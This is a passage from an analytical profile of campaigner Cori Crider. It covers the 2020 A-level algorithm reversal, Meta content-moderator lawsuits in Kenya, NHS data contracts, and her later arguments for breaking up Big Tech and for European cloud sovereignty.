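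Taylor also explained why many students would never accept the results. Suppose 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them do badly on the day and get a B. Without an exam, the model has to pick those 200, although each of them would probably have got an A. Even if the totals are right, each of the 200 has a reasonable complaint. This is close to Crider's objection, and Taylor thought no better algorithm would have solved the problem. He said Ofqual had advised holding socially distanced exams or, failing that, delaying exams, before resorting to calculated grades.

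The government gave in on 17 August and let students keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. Parfitt-Ford's lawyers were less than 24 hours from filing his claim, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *U-turn on A-level algorithm in wake of JR threats* (2020). This challenge also ended without a ruling, this time before a case had reached court.

The threat of a lawsuit was only part of the pressure. Scotland had abandoned a similar system on 11 August, students were protesting in the streets, and another campaign group, the Good Law Project, was preparing a claim over the lack of proper appeals. Taylor's account of the decisive weekend is mostly about a quarrel with Williamson over whether students could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual's board expected such appeals to give 85% or 90% of candidates their teachers' grades anyway, but too late for some university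 places, so it concluded that it might as well give everyone those grades. Taylor mentioned Ofqual's legal duties when explaining that decision, but not the threatened lawsuits.

Foxglove's *We put a stop to the A Level grading algorithm!* credits both legal threats and "mass petitions and national disgust". That seems fair, although the public anger probably mattered more. The lawyers turned that anger into specific legal objections with a deadline, which made it harder for ministers to wait for the protests to fade.

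The result also went beyond Foxglove's request for more weight for teachers' grades and a free appeal. But students at schools that had graded cautiously fell behind those at more generous schools, and David Simmonds, an MP on the committee, said that he now received more complaints about the reversal than about the original results.

### Facebook's moderators

Crider's argument against Facebook, the company now called Meta, focused on content moderators, whom the company preferred to keep out of sight. Moderators check posts and remove those that break the rules, which can mean watching killings and child abuse for hours a day. Journalists had exposed their conditions several times, but Crider thought neither unions nor human rights groups had followed up with a sustained campaign. "Without these 35,000 workers, the platform doesn't exist," she told Welcome to the Jungle in 2020.

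Most of the moderators worked for contractors. Crider called it a fiction that moderation was not part of Facebook's core business, and compared it to Uber's claim that its drivers were self-employed. Under this arrangement, an underpaid or traumatised moderator had a complaint against the contractor, and Facebook could say that it was not the employer. Moderators had to process hundreds of posts a day, meet an accuracy target of 98%, and keep their work secret even from their families. Mental health support consisted largely of coaching, breathing exercises and yoga, and some wellness coaches told Crider that managers wanted to know who had come to see them and what they had discussed. When Facebook's contractors required some moderators to work in the office during the pandemic, she asked why people essential enough to run that risk were not employees.

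The comparison with Uber is limited because the moderators already had an employer. When the UK Supreme Court ruled in February 2021 that Uber's drivers were "workers", with some employment rights, nobody else claimed to employ them. It is also ordinarily lawful for one company to buy services from another. Facebook said it required its contractors to provide good pay and access to counselling. To hold Facebook responsible, a court would have to look beyond the contracts and consider who controlled the work in practice.

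In May 2022 Daniel Motaung sued Meta and the outsourcing company Sama in Kenya, with Foxglove supporting his Kenyan lawyer, Mercy Mutemi. Motaung, a South African, had moved to Nairobi in 2019 to moderate Facebook posts for Sama, and lost his job after trying to organise his colleagues. He alleged forced labour, human trafficking through misleading job advertisements, and union-busting. Sama denied mistreating its staff. Meta argued that a Kenyan court had no power over it because it was not based in Kenya and had never employed Motaung. In February 2023 a judge refused to remove Meta from the case.

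In a second case, more than 180 moderators sued over their dismissals after Sama announced in January 2023 that it was giving up Facebook moderation. They also alleged that Majorel, the contractor taking over the work, was refusing to hire people who had worked for Sama. In June, before hearing all the evidence, Justice Byram Ongaya made an interim ruling that Meta was the moderators' principal employer and Sama merely its agent, because the work was Meta's and they did it on Meta's systems. This was very nearly Crider's argument. Settlement talks failed that October. On 20 September 2024, the month Crider stepped back as a director, Kenya's Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals and held that it could be sued in Kenya in both cases.

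Foxglove lists "landmark judgements in cases against Meta" among the achievements of Crider's years there. The description is reasonable, because the judgements let workers sue a foreign technology company in the country where they worked. They settled who could be sued and where, but not whether anyone had broken the law. In December 2024 the moderators' lawyers filed medical reports in which a Kenyan psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the moderators. By the spring of 2025 neither case had reached a full trial, and Motaung had been waiting for almost three years.

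Foxglove also backed a lawsuit in Kenya over posts that Facebook had failed to remove. Abrham Meareg, an Ethiopian, sued Meta in December 2022 after gunmen murdered his father, a chemistry professor whom Facebook posts had identified and threatened. He and his fellow claimants wanted changes to Facebook's algorithm and a compensation fund of about $1.6 billion. Meta again disputed the court's power to hear the case, and lost on that point in April 2025.

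### Patient records and ministers' messages

The National Health Service holds medical records on almost everyone in England, and Foxglove's campaigns about them had mixed results. In March 2020 the NHS brought in several technology companies to build a store of data on the pandemic. One was Palantir, an American company known for its work for intelligence agencies, which charged £1 for its first contract. Foxglove and the news website openDemocracy demanded to see the agreements, and the government published them in June, shortly before the two organisations were due to go to court. They later sued over a £23 million extension of Palantir's contract, and in March 2021 the government promised to consult the public before using Palantir for work beyond the pandemic.

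That summer the NHS planned to copy all family doctors' patient records in England into a central database for planning and research. It said the database would improve care and that codes would replace names and other direct identifiers. Foxglove and doctors' and patients' organisations threatened legal action because the NHS had given patients only a few weeks to learn of the plan and opt out. More than a million people opted out, and the NHS delayed the scheme, then postponed it indefinitely.

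In November 2023 NHS England nevertheless awarded a larger contract, worth up to £330 million, to a group of companies led by Palantir to connect data across the health service. Foxglove and its allies again began legal action, but did not stop the contract. The NHS replied that Palantir would handle data only on NHS instructions and could not use the data for its own purposes. Foxglove says that earlier that year Palantir's British head, Louis Mosley, declined to debate Crider, so she put her case to a cardboard cut-out of him.

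The challenge to ministers' use of WhatsApp did reach judgment, and Foxglove's side lost. Foxglove supported The Citizens, a campaign group, which argued that ministers and officials were breaking the law by discussing government business on private phones and setting messages to delete themselves, which meant historians and public inquiries would never see those records. The government answered that it had rules for saving anything important and that the law did not oblige it to keep every message. In April 2022 the High Court agreed. It held that the Public Records Act requires departments to make arrangements for choosing and preserving records, but leaves them considerable freedom over what to keep.

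## Leaving Foxglove and arguing for the break-up of Big Tech

Even a complete victory for Facebook's Kenyan moderators would leave Meta about as large and powerful as before. Crider had been writing about the power of technology monopolies since at least 2022, when she published a Foxglove blog post on how to see through their claims about themselves and why it should matter to everyone. She stepped back as a director of Foxglove in September 2024. Foxglove announced that Martha Dark and Rosa Curling would stay on as co-executive directors and that Alix Dunn was joining the board as a non-executive director. Dunn later interviewed Crider on her podcast, Computer Says Maybe, where Crider called herself "a recovering litigator".

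### Two think tanks

Crider became a senior fellow at two organisations. One is the Open Markets Institute in Washington, which has been independent since September 2017 and whose executive director is Barry Lynn, according to InfluenceWatch's *Open Markets Institute*. Most of its team came from New America, a think tank that Google helped to fund. They left soon after Lynn publicly praised a €2.4 billion EU fine on Google, although New America's president denied that Google had anything to do with their departure.

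Open Markets now takes no corporate money. In August 2021, its largest donors were the Knight Foundation and an anonymous donor, who each gave more than $1 million, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Funders and supporters*. The Hewlett, Kauffman and Open Society foundations gave smaller amounts. Four of the thirteen donors listed were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check where all the money came from. Hewlett awarded another $300,000 in October 2024, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Open Markets*.

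The other organisation is the Future of Technology Institute (FOTI), a Brussels think tank also known as the Future of Tech Institute. Foxglove describes Crider as a senior fellow there, but by April 2026 she was its executive director, according to FOTI's *About Us* and press reports that month. FOTI also refuses corporate funding. It is a project of the Belgian Meliore Foundation, which runs programmes and makes grants with money from philanthropic partners. One partner, the Ford Foundation, gave Meliore $600,000 in 2024, but for a different project.

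Crider also advises philanthropic organisations on tackling market concentration.

### The case she made in 2024

Crider set out her argument in two articles at the end of 2024. Project Syndicate published the first, "The EU Must Break Up Big Tech", on 8 November. Crider addressed it to Teresa Ribera, the Spanish minister about to take charge of competition and climate policy at the European Commission. The other appeared in Politico, and its opening is in Crider, *Breaking up with Google*.

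The argument is roughly as follows. Google, Microsoft and Amazon control most of the world's cloud infrastructure, the data centres whose storage and computing power other companies rent. The dominant firms also hold enormous amounts of data. AI developers need both, so European developers depend on companies they might have hoped to compete with. Fines and warnings have not weakened the dominant firms' control. The EU should therefore make Google sell part of its advertising business, which would also help climate policy.

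The argument has a gap, because selling an advertising business would not change who owns the cloud, and Microsoft and Amazon would lose nothing. The ad tech case offered the most immediate chance of a break-up because the Commission had already opened it, and Crider may have seen it mainly as a precedent.

### Cloud computing and Mistral

Crider said the three companies held two-thirds of the global cloud market and that their share was growing rapidly. About a year later Roslyn Layton, a telecoms researcher writing in ProMarket, put it at 60%. Estimates vary with what counts as cloud computing, so Crider's figure was close enough, but Layton's doesn't suggest rapid growth. Crider could have made a stronger claim about Europe, where three American providers held 70% of the market in 2025 and European providers only 15%, according to Michels's *Three Predictions for Sovereign Cloud in 2026*,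 published by the software company Broadcom.

The danger of concentration on this scale was clear on 20 October 2025, when a fault at Amazon Web Services, the largest provider, took down websites, payment systems and the British tax authority. But Layton doubted that breaking up Amazon's cloud business would help much. A break-up would take years, smaller providers would have less to invest in their technology, and many customers lack the staff to run their systems on two clouds at once. Layton preferred to make the big providers pay towards more resilient networks.

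Smaller providers might break down more often and still do less damage, since each failure would affect fewer customers. Crider had not claimed that they would break down less often. The reduction in damage depends on customers spreading out, and if most moved to the largest new company, the risk would soon return.

Crider's example of a European AI company coming under the tech giants' influence was Mistral, a French developer that announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024. The example was weak, because Microsoft invested only €15 million and Britain's competition authority decided that May that the deal gave Microsoft too little influence to justify a merger investigation. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion and became Mistral's largest shareholder.

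Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's biggest tech CEOs form lobby group to von der Leyen* that by June 2026 Mistral was lobbying alongside ASML, Airbus, SAP and other large European companies. They wanted Brussels to cut rules faster and rethink its approach to mergers so that Europe could build its own champions. Crider also wants strong European challengers, but looser merger rules sit awkwardly with her campaign against concentrated power.

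Her broader point about AI has held up better. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the world's strongest models, have relied on the three cloud giants for billions of dollars and much of their computing power, though no cloud company owns either of them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company without the giants' backing, came close to matching OpenAI's best model in January 2025, so that backing is not essential. No European company has caught up with the leaders.

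Breaking the giants' hold on computing would not necessarily change that. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group usually sceptical of antitrust intervention, argued in a 2026 issue brief that Europe needs more computing capacity but that capacity alone will not produce leading models. American laboratories also invest faster and on a larger scale.

### Google's advertising business

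When someone opens a news page, the publisher's software, called an ad server, offers the empty space for sale. An exchange runs an auction among advertisers, who bid through buying tools, and the winner's advertisement appears almost at once. Google has a leading product at every stage, so it can represent the seller and many of the buyers while also running the auction. The Commission alleged that Google used this position to favour its own exchange, AdX, for instance by supplying AdX in advance with the best rival bid it had to beat.

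Crider wrote in Politico that the EU had been the first to recognise the danger of technology monopolies, but that its enforcement had never matched its rhetoric. By then, the Commission had fined Google about €8 billion in three cases since 2017, and a court had just annulled the smallest of those fines. The total was roughly one month's profit in 2024 for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Commission also ordered Google to change its behaviour, so the size of the fines is only a partial measure of its enforcement.

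The better argument for a break-up is that such orders are hard to enforce. Regulators would have to keep watching auctions that last a fraction of a second and run on software that Google writes and can change. A different owner of the exchange would have no reason to favour Google's other products, so regulators would have less to watch.

Crider overstated how far the Commission had gone. She wrote that it had concluded in 2023 that only "mandatory divestment", a forced sale, would restore competition. That was a preliminary view in charges that Google had yet to answer. It was also a bold view because, according to Linklaters' *We need to talk*, the Commission had never successfully forced a sale in an antitrust case and had come closest with a failed attempt in 1973.

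On 5 September 2025 the Commission ruled that Google had been abusing its dominance in ad servers and buying tools since 2014. It fined the company €2.95 billion and told it to end its conflicts of interest, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Impact of the EC decision on Google's AdTech*. Google had 60 days to propose how it would do so. Crider thought this kind of penalty inadequate, but the Commission had left open the break-up she wanted. Two weeks later Ribera went further and said that Google should sell parts of the business (Crofts, Vasant and Hirst, 2025, *Google's adtech abuse warrants 'joint' EU-US solution, Ribera says*).

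Google promised to appeal. Its head of regulatory affairs, Lee-Anne Mulholland, said the changes would make it harder for thousands of European businesses to earn money, in an update to Taylor (2023), *The European Commission announcement about our advertising technology*. Small advertisers and websites may well find it simpler to use one company's linked tools. That November Google offered to change how the tools worked but not to sell any of them, and Crider's colleague Max von Thun called on the Commission to reject the offer and force a break-up, according to Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Condemns Google's Paltry AdTech Remedies in the EU Case*.

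By then the case had also become a trade dispute. President Trump threatened tariffs to "nullify the unfair penalties", according to Digiday's *Google's ad tech breakup is now a political hot potato*. The Commission risked American retaliation if it pressed on, but backing down would show other companies that pressure from Washington worked.

### The American cases

Crider had used the American cases to answer the charge that Europe was simply protecting its own companies. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, in Washington, had ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, and the Justice Department was seeking a break-up. She was right that American judges could reach the same view as Brussels about liability, but they were much more cautious about remedies.

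In September 2025 Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Instead, he barred exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share its search index and user behaviour data with competitors, according to Oxford Analytica's *Instead of breaking it up, the European Commission has fined Google*. One reason was that AI chatbots had begun to offer people another way to look things up. That is awkward for Crider, who had argued that the giants were closing off the field of AI. Google and the government both appealed in early 2026.

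In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, who heard the advertising case in Virginia, held that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publishers' ad servers and for ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied its products in those markets together. At the remedy trial that September, the Justice Department asked her to order the sale of AdX, Google's ad exchange. During closing arguments in November, she said she was concerned about how long a sale would take, particularly as an appeal was likely. She noted that an order on conduct could take effect much sooner.

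It is also unclear how many of the harms Crider described would end if Google sold AdX. She blamed Google's advertising monopoly for devastating the finances of European journalism. A fairer auction would probably let publishers keep more of what advertisers pay. But newspapers also lost their classified advertisements to specialist websites and much of their audience to social media, and selling AdX would not bring either back.

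Google's other advertising would be unaffected. The division that places advertisements on other companies' websites and apps brought in about $30 billion of Alphabet's $350 billion revenue in 2024, while far more came from advertisements on Google's own services, such as Search and YouTube. For this reason, the academic article *Google Adtech* (2025) argues that the Commission may have defined the market too narrowly. It suggests letting rival advertising networks serve Google's own platforms and having users choose between them.

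The economist Daron Acemoglu had raised a wider objection several years earlier, in Project Syndicate's *Busting Big Tech*. He warned that antitrust enforcement alone would not steer technology towards helping workers and citizens, and away from surveillance and the loss of good jobs. Smaller companies with the same incentives might build much the same products.

### The climate argument

Crider lives in Barcelona, where a drought had limited households to 200 litres of water a day earlier in 2024. American companies were building huge AI data centres in Spain, and these need water as well as electricity. She accused the companies of hiding their environmental impact and cited a study suggesting that their carbon emissions could be 662% higher than reported.

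That number, from an analysis *The Guardian* published in September 2024, is narrower than she made it sound. It covers only emissions between 2020 and 2022 from data centres that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple owned, not the companies' total emissions. Companies can subtract emissions by buying certificates for renewable energy generated elsewhere. *The Guardian* compared those reduced figures with the emissions from the electricity that local grids supplied. The companies disclose both figures, so "hide" is too strong, although they prefer to advertise the lower one.

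Whatever the right figure, selling an ad exchange would not close a data centre. Crider linked competition to climate indirectly. She argued that Big Tech's power held back smaller AI models that use less energy, and that a healthier press would help to build public consent for the EU's Green Deal. Both are possible, but more competition in AI could also mean more companies building data centres. The climate argument is the least convincing part of her case.

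### The "kill switch"

The 2024 Politico article presented breaking up Google as a way for Europe to support its American ally. After Trump returned to office, Crider increasingly treated the United States as part of the problem. In 2025, with trade talks under way, she and the technologist Robin Berjon, now also at FOTI, wrote that Europe should not give up its technology laws to get a deal. In *Digital sovereignty can't be bargained away*, they proposed enforcing those laws, breaking up the monopolies and investing the proceeds in Europe's digital infrastructure.

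That November FOTI and Open Markets helped organise a discussion in Berlin on a European cloud. Open Future's *Cloud infrastructure as a foundation for digital sovereignty* (2026), which drew on the discussion, contrasts cloud computing with energy and telecommunications. In those industries, EU law makes companies separate their networks from the services that run on them and give competitors fair access.

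In April 2026 FOTI published a study of the cloud services that European defence ministries use. Its researchers searched contract notices and official websites in the 27 EU countries and Britain, and found that 23 of the 28 relied on American providers. They rated 16 as high risk, including Germany, Poland and Britain, because those countries used American companies directly or depended on technology that might not work without them. Seven more, including France, used European contractors that built on American systems. Only Austria seemed largely independent, and there was too little information to judge the other four.

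Crider called this exposure to a "kill switch". She told Desmarais (2026), in *Europe's defence cloud reliance risks US 'kill switch,' think tank warns*, that it was "a genuine, imminent risk". She gave two examples from 2025. Microsoft blocked the accounts of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after Trump imposed sanctions on him, and the American company Maxar restricted Ukraine's access to satellite images when Washington paused intelligence sharing. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court itself, and the Maxar case did not involve cloud computing. Still, both cases suggest that a European customer could lose an American service because of a decision in Washington.

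The study is less informative about how much damage a cut-off would do, because a contract notice can show that a ministry buys Microsoft's products but often doesn't show whether it uses them for payroll or for commanding troops. FOTI's researchers consider their count conservative because many defence contracts are secret.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft now sell "sovereign" clouds, which keep data in Europe under local supervision. Crider dismissed these as "sovereign-washing", because the companies could not keep updating the software if sanctions forbade it. Two months earlier, the Dutch research institute Clingendael had similarly concluded in *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026) that such products do not resolve Europe's worries about confidentiality or continuity of service.

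### What leaving would cost

Opponents mostly reply that Europe cannot afford to leave or would be worse off if it did. In *Europe's armed forces are too reliant on US cloud providers, report finds* (Sawers, 2026), Crider answered that "the goal is not immediate or total replacement" but enough resilience to get through a crisis. Her position here is surprisingly close to that of ICLE, which also accepts in its brief that some dependence is inevitable and recommends making it more secure and diversified.

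The Commission presented a package of measures on technological sovereignty on 3 June 2026. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would exclude non-EU providers from parts of the market. The Commission put the cost at €18 billion at most. In October the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank, estimated it at €115 billion over ten years, according to Woollacott (2026), in *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, funded the research.

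The estimate also deserves some scepticism because up to €80 billion of it is spill-over costs to private companies, which the lobby group links to the Commission's power to extend the restrictions to industries such as banking and energy. Much of this cost might not arise if the Commission never used that power. But the researchers also counted €33.3 billion in direct costs to public budgets, nearly twice the Commission's highest figure for the total cost. Most of the cost they identified comes from rewriting software designed for American clouds, and any customer who moves will face some of that.

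Quality may be a harder problem than money. Defence officials consider European cloud and AI technology eight to ten years behind American technology and warn that replacing American systems too quickly could endanger security, according to IO+'s *EU wants to exclude U.S. tech. Defense warns of risks* (2026). CEPA's *Decoupling from the US cloud* argues that, at least in the short run, Europe can catch up in productivity only by relying more on American technology.

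In 2026, Crider's side also gained a better example than the two she had used. The US government stopped the AI company Anthropic from giving foreign users its most advanced models, according to Encompass' *Europe's tech sovereignty package is about reducing risk not building strength*, which also cautions that reducing dependence and becoming more competitive can conflict. Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported in November that members of the European Parliament wanted the new cloud law to do both.
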